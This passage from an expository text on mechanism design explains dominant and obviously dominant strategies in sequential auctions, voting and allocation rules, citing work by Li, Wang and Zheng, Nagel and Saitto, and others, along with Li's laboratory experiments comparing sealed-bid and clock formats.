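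Truth-telling is not dominant under the ordinary median rule when three voters report in sequence. Suppose Clara reports R, and Ben plans to report R if Ada reports L, and L if she reports M. If Ada truthfully reports L, the median of L, R and R is R, her last choice. If she reports M, the median of M, L and R is M, which she prefers.

For some functions, truth-telling stops being dominant if one agent learns anything about another's report. Suppose Ada and Ben use a strategy-proof rule and each also pays a lump sum that depends only on the other's report, which leaves the rule strategy-proof. Suppose also that a switch between any two of Ben's reports changes Ada's lump sum by more than the rest of the decision is worth to her, and the same holds for Ben. If Ben learns anything about Ada's report, he can base his own report on it and leave her worse off for telling the truth than for lying.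 In such cases essentially only the direct mechanism has truthful dominant strategies, and Wang and Zheng give the exact condition for this.

### Reactions

Checking a whole chain of changes is laborious, so Wang and Zheng also give a condition on the mechanism itself, which concerns only the points where one agent can first react to another's action. The mechanism is reaction-proof if no such reaction makes a lie better than the truth for the agent who moved earlier. They proved that, for a strategy-proof function, truth-telling is dominant exactly when the mechanism is reaction-proof.

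In one of their examples, four people vote on five options, A to E. Each prefers either options nearer A or options nearer E. The outcome starts at E, and each vote for A moves it one step towards A. They vote in turn, and only the third voter sees the first one's vote. The first voter's honest vote moves the outcome one step in her favour. At worst, the third voter responds by moving it one step back, which leaves the first voter no worse off than if she had lied. If the fourth voter could also see her vote, the two together could move the outcome two steps back, and the first voter might then do better by lying.

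A stronger condition, which is easier to check, is that whenever Ben can react to Ada's choice between two actions, one of those actions must settle her payoff before he reacts. This is why information about earlier prices is harmless in a clock auction. A bidder who left at an earlier price has lost, so nothing the others do afterwards can affect her. Wang and Zheng use the same condition for a sequential version of top trading cycles. People say whether they want something they already own, then whose possessions include their favourite object, and finally which object it is. The others can react to a person's answers only once she has left with her object.

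Information about the current price can stop truth-telling from being dominant when prices rise in whole dollars and the auctioneer breaks ties at random. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a value of 1 or 2. At a price of 1, Ada decides whether to stay, and Ben sees her decision and plans to copy it. If Ada's value is 2 and she stays, the price rises to 2 and she gains nothing. If she leaves, Ben leaves too, and she has an even chance of getting the object for 1, which is worth 0.5 to her.

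Wang and Zheng show how much an auctioneer can reveal without creating this problem. In their "open-by-two" auction, bidders decide in turn at each price whether to stay, and everyone knows all decisions at earlier prices. Until two bidders have stayed at the current price, those yet to decide learn only that at most one has stayed. Once two have stayed, they see every decision made at that price so far.

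A later bidder, Dan, can tell whether Ada stayed or left at the current price only if another bidder has stayed without knowing Ada's decision. In that case, Ada loses the auction if she leaves, so Dan's reaction makes no difference to her. Wang and Zheng proved that truthful bidding is dominant in this auction, and that it would no longer be dominant if any bidder were given any more information.

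### Lies in equilibrium

Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, study what happens when planners collect preferences in turn without checking whether truth-telling remains dominant. In Wake County, North Carolina, parents choosing schools can see summaries of the preferences that others have already submitted. Some Estonian municipalities publish individual families' preferences for kindergarten places.

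In the second-price auction, Ben can hurt Ada because a losing bidder can change the price without changing his own payoff. Economists call a rule that allows this bossy. Under a non-bossy rule, if a change in someone's report leaves her own payoff the same, it leaves everyone else's the same too. The median rule, top trading cycles and the uniform rule for dividing a fixed amount are all non-bossy. Such rules are safe when people report in turn and everyone knows everyone's preferences, since a later agent who is indifferent between two reports cannot use them to reward or punish anyone. Schummer and Velez found that they can be unsafe when preferences are private.

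In their first example, Ada, Ben, Clara and Dan divide four units by the uniform rule and announce their ideal amounts in that order. Each person's payoff is minus the distance between the amount they get and their ideal. Ada's ideal is 2, 2.5 or 3. Clara and Dan each want 2 if Ada's ideal is 2, and nothing otherwise. Ben's ideal is 1 or 2, and all six combinations of Ada's and Ben's ideals are equally likely.

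Suppose Ada's ideal is 3, Ben's is 1, and Clara and Dan want nothing. If everyone were honest, all four would get what they want. But there is an equilibrium in which Ada reports 2.5 when her ideal is 3. Nobody reports 3 in this equilibrium, so if Ben hears a 3, the others' strategies don't determine what he should infer. He concludes that Ada's ideal is 2. He then expects Clara and Dan to ask for 2 each, which would leave him with one unit whether he reports 1 or 2, so he may report 2. But Clara and Dan ask for nothing, so Ada and Ben each get two units, one less than Ada wants and one more than Ben wants. Ada foresees this and reports 2.5, which gets her 2.5 units. She is strictly better off lying, although the uniform rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy.

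The order of reports can be misleading too. In the second example, people announce their ideals anonymously in random order, and their preferences are independent. One person's set of possible ideals differs from the others', and listeners take an unexpectedly high first report to be hers. They then exaggerate their own ideals because they wrongly believe this cannot change what they get.

Schummer and Velez proved that neither problem can occur under the following conditions, given a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule:

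- If the order is fixed and known, every combination of the individual agents' possible types must itself be possible.
- If the order is random, all agents must also have the same set of possible types. In addition, an agent's payoff must not change when the others swap reports among themselves.

Every equilibrium of the kind they study then gives everyone the same payoff as honesty, and honest reporting is a best reply in each of them. These conditions allow types to be strongly correlated, so they are weaker than they may look. The first example would no longer work if every combination of the listed ideals had even a tiny probability, because Ben could not be sure what Clara and Dan wanted. The examples depend on this kind of certainty, but in a large school district few parents can rule out any preference another family might have.

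### Ex post equilibrium and as-if dominance

If Ben bids his value honestly in the auction where he sees Ada's bid, she cannot do better than to bid honestly too. Honest bidding is therefore still an ex post equilibrium, in which each agent relies on the others to follow their strategies. Nagel and Saitto (2025) point out in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that this reliance requires Ada to have the right belief about Ben's strategy, and Ben to resolve his indifference between losing bids in the way she expects.

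A designer may still want to give up dominance because information can help agents. An agent who has seen the others' moves has fewer possibilities to think through and can more easily tell whether the auctioneer is following the rules. But unless truth-telling is obviously dominant when everyone sees everything, revealing enough information destroys dominance and leaves only an ex post equilibrium.

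Nagel and Saitto propose a standard between the two. A mechanism is as-if dominant if it meets two conditions:

1. Each agent has a strategy that is best whenever the others' behaviour depends only on their own private information, not on what they have seen.
2. Every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

Under this standard, an agent who overlooks that others might react to her moves will think she has a dominant strategy, and an agent who considers their reactions will find no reason to deviate. Every mechanism with dominant strategies meets this standard.

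In the ultimatum game, Ada proposes how to divide a dollar, and Ben accepts or rejects her proposal. If he rejects it, both get nothing. If Ben's answer could not depend on the offer, Ada would do best to demand the whole dollar. But Ben sees the offer before he answers, and he loses nothing by rejecting an offer of zero, so accepting only positive offers is among his best strategies. If he plays that strategy, Ada gets nothing by demanding the whole dollar and would do better to offer him a cent, so demanding the whole dollar is not a dominant strategy.

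The auction in which Ben sees Ada's bid fails the test for a similar reason. Ben loses nothing by planning to bid 9 if Ada bids 10, so this plan is one of his best strategies, but honest bidding is not Ada's best reply to it. The ordinary open auction passes, even if bidders may jump ahead.

### Why eBay hides the leading bid

A clock auction needs all bidders present at once, which is impractical for a website with many small sales. On eBay, buyers can bid at any time before a deadline, and the highest bidder pays about the second-highest bid. The site shows the losing bids but not the leading one. Nagel and Saitto explain this policy with a theorem about second-price auctions in which bidders arrive at different times. Such an auction is as-if dominant if and only if, for every amount β, nobody learns whether someone else has bid at least β until the final price is certain to be at least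 β.

Suppose Ada has bid 10, Clara has bid 4, and Ben, whose value is 7, visits the site. If he could see Ada's bid, he would know he could not win at a price he was willing to pay. He would be indifferent between all losing bids, so he might bid 9 and raise her price. If he did this only when the leading bid was 10, Ada would have a reason to bid 11.

If Ben sees only Clara's 4, he can raise Ada's price only by bidding more than 4, and any such bid might win. Bidding 9 would lose him money if the leading bid were 8, and bidding 5 would forfeit a gain if it were 6, so he has a reason to bid exactly 7. Nagel and Saitto proved that no as-if dominant auction of this kind reveals more than an auction that shows the reserve price, all losing bids, and who bid and when. They note that the car auction site Copart and the US government's surplus auctions use this format.

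Hiding the leading bid also discourages sellers from bidding on their own goods under another name. A seller who saw a leading bid of 10 could safely bid 9. If she cannot see it, her fake bid may win, and she would lose the sale. Nagel and Saitto showed that she cannot expect to gain from a fake bid if the reserve price is optimal, Myerson's regularity condition holds, and each bidder visits once and bids honestly. If the site revealed more, she could sometimes expect to gain.

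The theorem shows that eBay's policy is good by this standard, but it doesn't show that eBay chose it for this reason. Nagel and Saitto recommend as-if dominance mainly for people who rarely meet, because bidders who meet often could use the extra information to collude.

### Paying the Clarke tax in turn

Indifference can also help the other agents. Suppose a project costs 300, split equally among Ada, Ben and Clara, who value it at 60, 70 and 250. The VCG mechanism with Clarke's payments carries out the project and taxes Clara 70, the combined loss she imposes on Ada and Ben.

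Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, let people announce their values in turn. Each person adds her value to the values announced before hers and follows this strategy:

- If the total reaches the cost, she announces 300.
- If it doesn't and others have yet to speak, she announces her value.
- If it doesn't and she is last, she announces 0.

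If Ada speaks last, the total is already enough for the project to go ahead, so she announces 300. This costs her nothing and does not change the decision, but it makes the project worthwhile even without Clara, so Clara's tax falls to zero. Apt and Estévez-Fernández calculate in *Sequential mechanism design* that nobody pays a tax in four of the six possible orders, those where Clara is not last. They also prove that for any values, some order eliminates all taxes if everyone follows the strategy, although a planner who doesn't know the values cannot tell which. No truthful direct mechanism that needs no outside money has a total payoff at least as high as the Clarke mechanism's for all values and higher for some.

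*Sequential mechanism design* calls these strategies dominant, but in a weaker sense than usual, because the definition holds the other people's announcements fixed. The 2008 paper calls them "optimal" instead. The difference matters because someone may gain by lying when later announcements respond to the lie. Suppose Clara's value is only 150, and the order is Clara, Ada, Ben. The values add up to 280, so the project should not go ahead, and Clara gets nothing if she is honest. If she announces 180, the total reaches 310 when Ben's turn comes, so he announces 300. The project goes ahead, and Clara pays no tax and gains 50, while Ada loses 40 and Ben loses 30. If Ben had announced his true value of 70, Clara would have paid a tax of 70 and lost 20 overall, so she gains from lying only because Ben's generous strategy removes the tax.

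### The cost of dominance in communication

A dominant-strategy mechanism may also require much longer messages. Suppose Ada and Ben are to get ten items each from a set of 20. Ada values one particular set of ten at 4, the remaining ten at 1, and any other set of ten at 0. For every split of the items into two halves, Ben values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The efficient rule splits the items into the two sets Ada values and gives Ben the one he prefers.

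There are 92,378 ways to split the items, and in the direct mechanism Ben must send one bit for each. If Ada first names her split, which takes 17 bits, Ben needs only one bit to choose a half. Truth-telling stays dominant as long as Ada doesn't reveal which half she prefers, because naming any other split gets her nothing.

Suppose there is a second group of 20 items, with preferences of the same kind. Ben can plan to give Ada the worse half in both groups if she names both splits truthfully, which is worth 2 to her. If she names a different split for the second group, he gives her the better half of the first group, which is worth 4. Truth-telling is still an ex post equilibrium, but it is no longer dominant. Settling the first group before discussing the second doesn't make it dominant again, because Ben can make his choice in the second group depend on what she said about the first.

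Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that, for this rule, every mechanism with dominant strategies needs exponentially many bits in the number of items, however its questions are ordered. An ex post mechanism needs bits only roughly in proportion to the number of items. The gap cannot be larger than exponential, because any mechanism can be replaced by one in which everyone reports at once, with at most an exponential increase in communication.

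*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) shows that in auctions with two bidders and a sufficiently rich set of possible valuations, dominance requires only polynomially more communication than ex post equilibrium. Dobzinski and colleagues found that this fails with three bidders. They also found exponential gaps in auctions that computer scientists had considered easy. When goods are substitutes, an ex post mechanism can find the efficient allocation with communication polynomial in the number of goods, but a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponentially many bits even with two bidders.

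Their results assume that every bidder sees every message and leave open how much private channels would help. Accepting slightly less than the efficient total can also greatly reduce the communication needed. For identical units, where each additional unit is worth less to a bidder, Dobzinski and colleagues found a dominant-strategy mechanism that comes as close as desired to the efficient total without exponential communication.

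## Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms

Bidders find their dominant strategy more easily in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Li (2017) proposed a definition that distinguishes the two formats in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever the agent could first abandon it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it.

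To state this exactly, take two complete plans sᵢ and sᵢ′ for a sequential mechanism. An information set I is an earliest point of departure if the plans choose different actions there and the agent could reach I under either plan. The plan sᵢ is obviously dominant for type tᵢ if, for every other plan sᵢ′ and every earliest point of departure I,

min uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ, h; tᵢ) ≥ max uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ, h; tᵢ).

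The minimum and the maximum are taken separately over the nodes h in I, the others' plans s₋ᵢ and any chance moves. While weak dominance compares two plans against the same behaviour by the others, obvious dominance requires the dominant plan to do at least as well as the alternative even if the others behave badly after the dominant plan and well after the alternative. Every obviously dominant strategy is therefore also weakly dominant. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

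Suppose Ada's value is 10 and the clock stands at 6. If she leaves, she gets 0. If she stays until 10, she either wins at a price of at most 10 or leaves with nothing, so her worst result is also 0. At 10, leaving gives her 0 and staying longer cannot give her more. Her strategy of staying until 10 therefore passes the test at every price.

In the sealed-bid auction, Ada acts only once. If she bids 10, she may lose and get 0. If she bids 11, she may win at a price of 2 and gain 8. Bidding 10 is therefore not obviously dominant. A bid of 10 would also win at a price of 2, but she can only see this by considering each possible rival bid separately.

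Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also resist some kinds of collusion. Li proved that no group of agents can make every member strictly better off by deviating together. If a group could, the first member to depart from her strategy would get more by deviating than she might have got by following it, which obvious dominance rules out. The result assumes that the agents cannot pay one another outside the mechanism.

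The Clarke tax fails this test. In the bridge example, Ada and Ben pay taxes of 20 and 10. If both reported gains of 40 instead, neither would pay tax and both would be better off. In a sequential mechanism they could also act as if their gains were 40. So if gains of 40 are possible, no mechanism can implement this rule in obviously dominant strategies.

### What makes a strategy obvious

Li gives two interpretations of the definition. One concerns an agent who cannot reason case by case. Suppose Ada ranks four outcomes abcd, and she and Ben choose simultaneously in one of these two games:

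| | Game 1, Ben goes left | Game 1, Ben goes right | Game 2, Ben goes left | Game 2, Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada goes up | a | c | a | c |
| Ada goes down | b | d | d | b |

Going up is dominant for Ada in game 1 but not in game 2, where going down is better if Ben goes right. But in both games, going up leads to a or c and going down leads to b or d. If this is all Ada understands, she cannot tell the games apart.

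Li calls two mechanisms indistinguishable to an agent if she faces the same sequences of choices in both, and the same outcomes can follow each sequence. A strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is weakly dominant in every mechanism that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. For example, a bidder may understand a second-price auction only as one in which she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. That description also fits a third-price auction, where bidding above one's value can be profitable. In a clock auction, a bidder with an equally vague understanding would still know to quit when the price reaches her value.

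The other interpretation concerns a designer with limited power to commit. As in the theory of credible auctions, she talks to each agent privately. She can make a promise to an agent only if he could detect a violation in at least some circumstances. Li proved that a designer can implement a social choice function with such promises exactly when some OSP mechanism implements it.

In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer can promise Ada that the price will not exceed Ada's bid, but she could then charge the third-highest bid without Ada noticing. Ada would then have a reason to bid more than her value of 10. In a clock auction, the auctioneer can promise that the price will only rise and that Ada can leave without paying. Staying until the price reaches 10 is then best for Ada, even if the auctioneer has invented the other bidders.

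### Personal clocks

Li characterised all OSP mechanisms for problems in which each agent is either in or out, such as winning an object or not, and has a single private value for being in. After deleting the branches that no type would take, every OSP mechanism is a personal-clock auction. From her first real choice onward, each agent faces one of two clocks:

- The price of being in rises, and she can leave for a fixed payment, often zero.
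- The payment for being out falls, and she can give up and stay in for a fixed payment.

The second clock suits purchases. In 2016, the United States government used falling offers to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations, and a station could keep its licence if it found its offer too low.

The clocks can differ between agents, jump by any amount and respond to other agents' choices, and the designer may tell an agent anything about those choices. But the payment for leaving has to be fixed. Suppose that two types of an agent take different actions at some point, and either type may end up out. Each type's worst payment when out must be at least as good as the other's best, so all these payments must be equal.

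The published theorem contained a mistake about the case where the price can no longer change and an agent has several ways to remain in the auction. The original definition required one of these actions to guarantee that she wins. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) gives a counterexample with two agents, Ada and Ben, whose values lie between 0 and 2. Ada first reports whether her value is exactly 1. If it is, she wins at a price of 1 when Ben's value is below 1, and otherwise nobody wins. If it isn't, she reports whether it is above or below 1, and she wins at a price of 1 if it is above.

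This mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, but neither of Ada's first answers guarantees that she wins. The corrected definition requires only that some plan for her remaining choices guarantees a win. The correction allows more game trees but does not change which functions a designer can implement.

### The revelation principle for obvious dominance

A designer cannot implement more functions in weakly dominant strategies by letting agents act in turn, because weak dominance compares the truth with each lie case by case. If telling the truth is at least as good for Ada as lying, both when Ben is of type 1 and when he is of type 2, it is also at least as good when she does not know his type.

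Obvious strategy-proofness requires that the worst result from telling the truth be at least as good as the best result from lying. Telling the truth can pass this test for each type of the other player and still fail when that type is unknown. Suppose Ada gets 3 from telling the truth and 2 from lying if Ben is of type 1, and 1 from telling the truth and 0 from lying if he is of type 2. If Ben reveals his type first, telling the truth passes in both cases. If Ada has to report first, it fails, because her worst result from telling the truth is 1 and her best result from lying is 2. The order of moves therefore matters, and considering only direct mechanisms is no longer enough.

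Bade and Gonczarowski replaced them with gradual revelation mechanisms, in which agents narrow down their types step by step. Agents act one at a time, and everyone sees every action. No agent moves twice in a row, and when an agent can settle everything that matters to her, she does so at once and reveals her whole type. A designer can implement a function in obviously dominant strategies if and only if a gradual revelation mechanism implements it with truthful reporting. In 2020, Andrew Mackenzie proved a similar principle for his round table mechanisms, in which agents take turns making public statements that narrow down their types.

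If every action is made public, a weakly dominant strategy may no longer be dominant, but an obviously dominant strategy remains obviously dominant. Obvious dominance requires that, at any information set where an agent could first deviate, the worst possible result of following the strategy is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating, across all nodes in the set. If she learns which node she is at, fewer results are possible, so the worst result of following the strategy cannot get worse and the best result of deviating cannot get better. Public actions also let others react to what she does, but the definition already allows for any reaction.

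Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, showed that obvious dominance and weak dominance coincide when agents move one at a time and see everything. Suppose Ada's strategy fails the test for obvious dominance at some point. The others see whether she follows it, so they can plan to produce its worst result if she does and the deviation's best result if she deviates. Against this plan she gains by deviating, so her strategy is not weakly dominant either. The result does not cover the sealed-bid auction, because Ben cannot see Ada's bid when he chooses his own.

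These principles still leave the designer to search through many game trees. When there are finitely many types, she can instead test the function f itself:

1. Start with all possible types. Link two types of an agent if one of them could get less from a truthful report, at worst, than from reporting the other type, at best.
2. Put types in the same group if a chain of links connects them. They have to take the same action.
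3. If an agent has more than one group, let her reveal which group she belongs to. Repeat the procedure with the types that remain.

The function is OSP-implementable exactly when this procedure always continues until the outcome is determined. The designer can make each split as soon as it is available, because ruling out types can only remove links.

Suppose Ada and Ben have values of 1, 2 or 3, the higher value wins and pays the lower, and Ada wins ties. Ada's three types are all linked at the start. For example, with a value of 3 she might gain nothing if she tells the truth, and she might gain 2 if she reports 1. Ben gets nothing if he reports 1, because he loses ties, and if his value is 1 he cannot gain by reporting more. His groups are therefore {1} and {2, 3}, and the designer first asks him whether his value is 1. If it is, Ada wins at a price of 1. If it isn't, Ada's groups become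 {1} and {2, 3}, and the designer asks her whether her value is 1. The designer then asks Ben whether his value is 2, and so on, as in a clock auction.

### Voting, rooms and hospitals

The median rule with three or more voters fails the test at the first step. If the first voter tells the truth, everyone else might choose her least favourite outcome, and if she lies, everyone else might choose her favourite. This links all her types, whichever voter goes first. Majority voting between two outcomes fails for the same reason. With two outcomes, Bade and Gonczarowski found that only "proto-dictatorships" remain, in which agents in turn can either impose a particular outcome or pass, until someone chooses between the two.

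An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can select the lowest peak. The designer starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up one step at a time until someone says stop. An agent whose peak is 40 should let the scale pass 30. If she then waits until 40 to say stop, the result will be between 30 and 40, and she likes every outcome in that range at least as much as 30.

More generally, any unanimous OSP rule for single-peaked preferences is a dictatorship with safeguards against extremism. Suppose Ada may choose any tax rate from 20% to 30%. If she wants a higher rate, it rises from 30% one percentage point at a time. Either Ada or Ben may stop it at any point, and Clara may stop it from 40% on. If Ada's peak is 50% and Ben's is 35%, Ben stops the rate at 35%. If Ada's peak is still 50% but Ben's is 60% and Clara's is 25%, Clara stops the rate at 40%. On a scale with discrete steps, the rule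 may also let some agents arbitrate between two neighbouring rates.

Top trading cycles, in which people who own rooms trade them, has no obviously strategy-proof implementation when there are three or more people with unrestricted preferences. Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara own rooms 1, 2 and 3, and each likes their own room least. Someone has to be the first to reveal anything about their preferences. Suppose it is Ada, and she likes room 2 best. If she says so, Ben and Clara may swap with each other and leave her with room 1. If she says she prefers room 3, Clara may want room 1, and Ada then gets room 3. Telling the truth is therefore not obviously dominant for Ada, so she can't go first, and by symmetry neither can Ben or Clara.

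A trade between two people can be obviously strategy-proof, since each only has to say whether she wants to swap. Bade and Gonczarowski showed that under any efficient, obviously strategy-proof rule for allocating rooms, at most two people at any moment own rooms they can trade. These rules may also include "lurkers", who wait for a particular room. A lurker can take any other room in a certain set, or wait and get the room she wants if nobody with a prior claim takes it. If someone does take it, she gets her second choice from the set.

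Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that for some school priorities, no OSP mechanism gives the same result as deferred acceptance. But if all schools rank the students in the same way, the students can choose one at a time in that order, and picking one's favourite remaining school is obviously dominant.

### Auctions of several goods

A clock auction of one good is obviously strategy-proof. Bade and Gonczarowski proved that no efficient auction of two goods in which losers pay nothing has this property, even if each bidder's value for both is the sum of her values for each. In their example, a bottle of wine and then a violin are sold by clock auction. A bidder values the wine at 4 and the violin at 5, and the price of the wine stands at 3. If she stays in, she may lose both auctions and get 0. If she drops out, she may get the violin for nothing and gain 5. Staying in is not obviously dominant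 because its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of dropping out, even though dropping out doesn't make her more likely to get the violin for nothing.

Selling all m goods as one bundle in a clock auction with n bidders guarantees at least 1/min(m, n) of the largest possible total value, or 10% with ten goods and ten bidders. Ron proved that no deterministic OSP mechanism guarantees more if bidders never lose money and never receive any. The result holds in each of three cases: when values are additive, when each bidder wants only one good, and when each wants one particular bundle that the designer does not know. The VCG mechanism is fully efficient in all three cases and easy to compute in the first two.

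The case of two identical units and two bidders shows why. Suppose a mechanism always achieves more than half of the largest total value, and each bidder may be one of these types, among others:

- A small bidder values one unit at 1 and gets nothing more from a second.
- A large bidder values one unit at 5 and gets nothing more from a second.
- A bundle bidder values the two units together at 16 and one alone at 0.

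Suppose Ada is the first bidder whose action depends on which of these types she is. If she is large and acts honestly, she may get nothing, because Ben may be a bundle bidder, in which case he must get both units. If she instead acts like a small bidder and Ben is small, each must get a unit, because serving only one of them would achieve exactly half the total. She then pays at most 1, because a small bidder would not pay more, so she gains at least 4. A large bidder must therefore act like a small one.

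If Ada instead acts like a bundle bidder and Ben is small, she gets both units for at most 4, since she would have to win them even if she valued the pair at only 4. She then gains at least 1, so a large bidder must also act like a bundle bidder. All three types therefore take the same action, and the same argument applies to Ben. So neither bidder can reveal anything that distinguishes these types, but the allocation of the units must depend on this information.

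Restricting bidders' values can avoid the problem. Suppose bidders have additive values and each values each good at 0, 3 or 5. Ron offers every good at a price of 3. In the first round, bidders take turns buying the goods they value at 5. In the second, they buy any remaining goods they value at 3. They gain only from the first round, so nothing that happens later can make an honest choice worse than a lie, and the result is efficient.

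### Prices offered in turn

A seller with one object can offer it to each buyer in turn at a fixed price and stop when someone accepts. It is obviously dominant for a buyer to accept when the price is below her value and refuse when it is above, since her choice determines her own payoff.

Suppose Ada and Ben have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If Ada refuses, the seller does best to offer Ben the object for 1/2, which yields 1/4 on average. A price of p for Ada therefore yields

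p(1 − p) + p · 1/4,

which is highest at p = 5/8. Ada accepts with probability 3/8 and Ben, if asked, with probability 1/2. The expected revenue is 15/64 + 10/64 = 25/64, or 93.75% of the optimal auction's 5/12. The object may go to the wrong person, for example when Ada values it at 0.7 and Ben at 0.9. A clock auction starting at 1/2 would reach the optimum, but it needs both buyers at once.

If buyers' values are independent, offering the object to each buyer in turn at a suitable fixed price gives the seller and buyers together at least half of what they would expect if the object always went to the person who values it most. Let M be the expected highest value, and set the price at M/2. If the object sells with probability q, the seller expects qM/2. Each buyer, whatever her value, finds the object unsold with probability at least 1 − q, and then gains any excess of her value over M/2.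 These excesses sum to at least M/2 on average, so the buyers expect at least (1 − q)M/2 in total. Adding the seller's revenue gives at least M/2.

The same argument works for revenue if the seller replaces each value v with its marginal revenue from Myerson's theory (2v − 1 in the uniform example) and counts negative amounts as zero. Under Myerson's regularity condition, suitable prices then yield at least half of the optimal revenue. For Ada and Ben, this method gives a price of 29/48 for both and yields 92% of the optimal revenue.

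The best possible guarantee depends on what the seller knows about the buyers and their order. By 2024, researchers had established the following shares of the optimal revenue:

| Buyers | Proven guarantee | Upper limit on any guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive in the worst order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrive in random order | 0.688 | 0.7235 |
| Arrive in an order the seller chooses | 0.7258 | 0.745 |
| Draw their values from the same distribution | 0.745 | 0.745 |

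### Planning ahead

Obvious dominance assumes that an agent can plan her own later moves. Staying in when the clock is at 6 is safe for Ada only because she intends to leave at 10. If she might forget to leave, she could win at 15 and lose 5. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan (2023) therefore defined strong obvious strategy-proofness, under which the recommended action must be at least as good as any other, whatever the agent does later. The clock auction fails this test. Posted prices pass because a buyer who gets one take-it-or-leave-it offer has no later moves to plan.

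Pycia and Troyan also considered agents who plan only some of their future moves. An agent who can plan one move ahead can still handle a clock auction whose price rises slowly. At a price of 6, she can plan to stay now and leave at the next price, which cannot make her worse off. When the next price arrives, she can make the same plan again.

Other economists have looked for standards between weak and obvious dominance. An agent might divide the possible situations into groups and compare the worst and best results within each group. Suppose Ada values the item at 10 in a second-price auction with whole-dollar bids. She can treat all rival bids of 10 or more as one group, because bidding 11 cannot gain her anything against them. But she has to consider each rival bid from 0 to 9 separately. If she grouped 8 and 9, her worst gain from bidding 10 would be 1, less than her best gain of 2 from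 bidding 11. Nagel and Saitto, in work separate from their theory of as-if dominance, rank all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much case-by-case reasoning remains after such grouping, which they use as a measure of complexity.

### Obvious games that are hard to play

Zhang argues that comparing one choice's worst result with another's best can misjudge which games are simple. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Each player should pick 10, since raising her number by one always gives her one more. But picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because she may get only 10 if she picks 10 and may get 203 if she picks 3. No strategy-proof sequential game with the same outcomes is OSP, and the game is in the most complex category under Nagel and Saitto's measure.

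Obvious dominance measures how much an agent has to think about what others might do, so a strategy can be obviously dominant and still hard to find. If White has a winning strategy in chess, it is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. A Sudoku puzzle even passes Pycia and Troyan's stronger test, because without other players there is nothing to be uncertain about, but the solver still has to find the right numbers.

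Zhang proposes a criterion based on neighbouring strategies, such as bids a dollar apart or rankings that differ by a swap of two adjacent entries. One strategy improves on another if it is never worse and sometimes better. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if an agent who keeps moving to a neighbouring strategy that improves on her current one always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts.

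The sealed-bid second-price auction and the number game meet this criterion. Serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance also meet it if every swap of two adjacent entries in a ranking can affect what the person submitting it gets. For each swap, she only has to consider the cases in which it decides which of the two she receives. Chess and Sudoku don't meet the criterion, because a strategy with two mistakes may not improve until the player corrects both.

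Every local improvement solvable mechanism is strategy-proof, but the reverse is not true. Suppose one person chooses 0, 1 or 2 and receives 1, 0 or 2 respectively. Choosing 2 is dominant, and even obviously dominant. But if she starts at 0 and only considers neighbouring numbers, she sees that 1 is worse and stops.

The criterion depends on which strategies count as neighbours. If all strategies do, it is the same as strategy-proofness, and it becomes more demanding as each strategy has fewer neighbours. Zhang uses the neighbours that the presentation of the mechanism suggests, so the same mechanism could pass or fail depending on how the designer describes it. Participants also have to make the comparisons. A clock auction prompts them to, because they decide at each price whether to stay a little longer, whereas in a sealed-bid auction they submit a single number. Both Li's theory and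 Zhang's therefore predict that bidders make fewer mistakes with a clock, but for different reasons.

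## Experiments comparing simultaneous and sequential mechanisms

Li tested the theory of obvious dominance in the laboratory by comparing pairs of strategy-proof mechanisms. The mechanisms in each pair implement the same function, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. Later experimenters changed one feature at a time, or studied mechanisms without dominant strategies, to find out why people make fewer mistakes in some sequential mechanisms.

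### Li's three pairs

In 2015, Li divided 144 students at Ohio State University into groups of four. Each group played ten auctions for a money prize, either all second-price auctions with sealed bids or all auctions with a rising clock. Each bidder knew her own value for the prize but not the others'. The gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value measures the bidders' mistakes, since it would be zero if everyone bid honestly.

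Participants might do better with a clock simply because they have seen such auctions before. Li therefore had the same groups play ten more auctions with an unfamiliar rule, under which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random surcharge of up to $3 and pay the surcharge too. Bidding one's value is still dominant, and obviously so with the clock. The average gaps were:

| | Sealed bids | Clock |
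|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone bid honestly, the winner of an ordinary auction could expect to gain about $4, which was less than the average error with sealed bids.

New groups of four then divided four prizes by serial dictatorship, with a random score determining the order. The prizes were worth between $0 and $1.25, and everyone knew their values. In one version, all four people submitted ranked lists at the same time. In the other, they took turns choosing from the remaining prizes. The dominant-strategy outcome occurred in 64% of games with lists and 93% of games with turns. Li repeated this comparison in 2017 with 404 new participants, who played only once and for stakes twelve times as high. The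 rates were 60% and 92%, and people who misranked the prizes on their lists lost $2.30 on average.

The results agree with Li's theory, but they don't show that obviousness caused the difference. A person who chooses in turn only has to pick the largest prize on the screen instead of ranking four, and she faces no uncertainty about the others' choices. In the clock auction, unlike the sealed-bid auction, bidders watch the price rise, decide while it is rising, and see how many rivals are left. Of these three features, obvious dominance requires only that bidders decide while the price is rising.

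### Taking the clock auction apart

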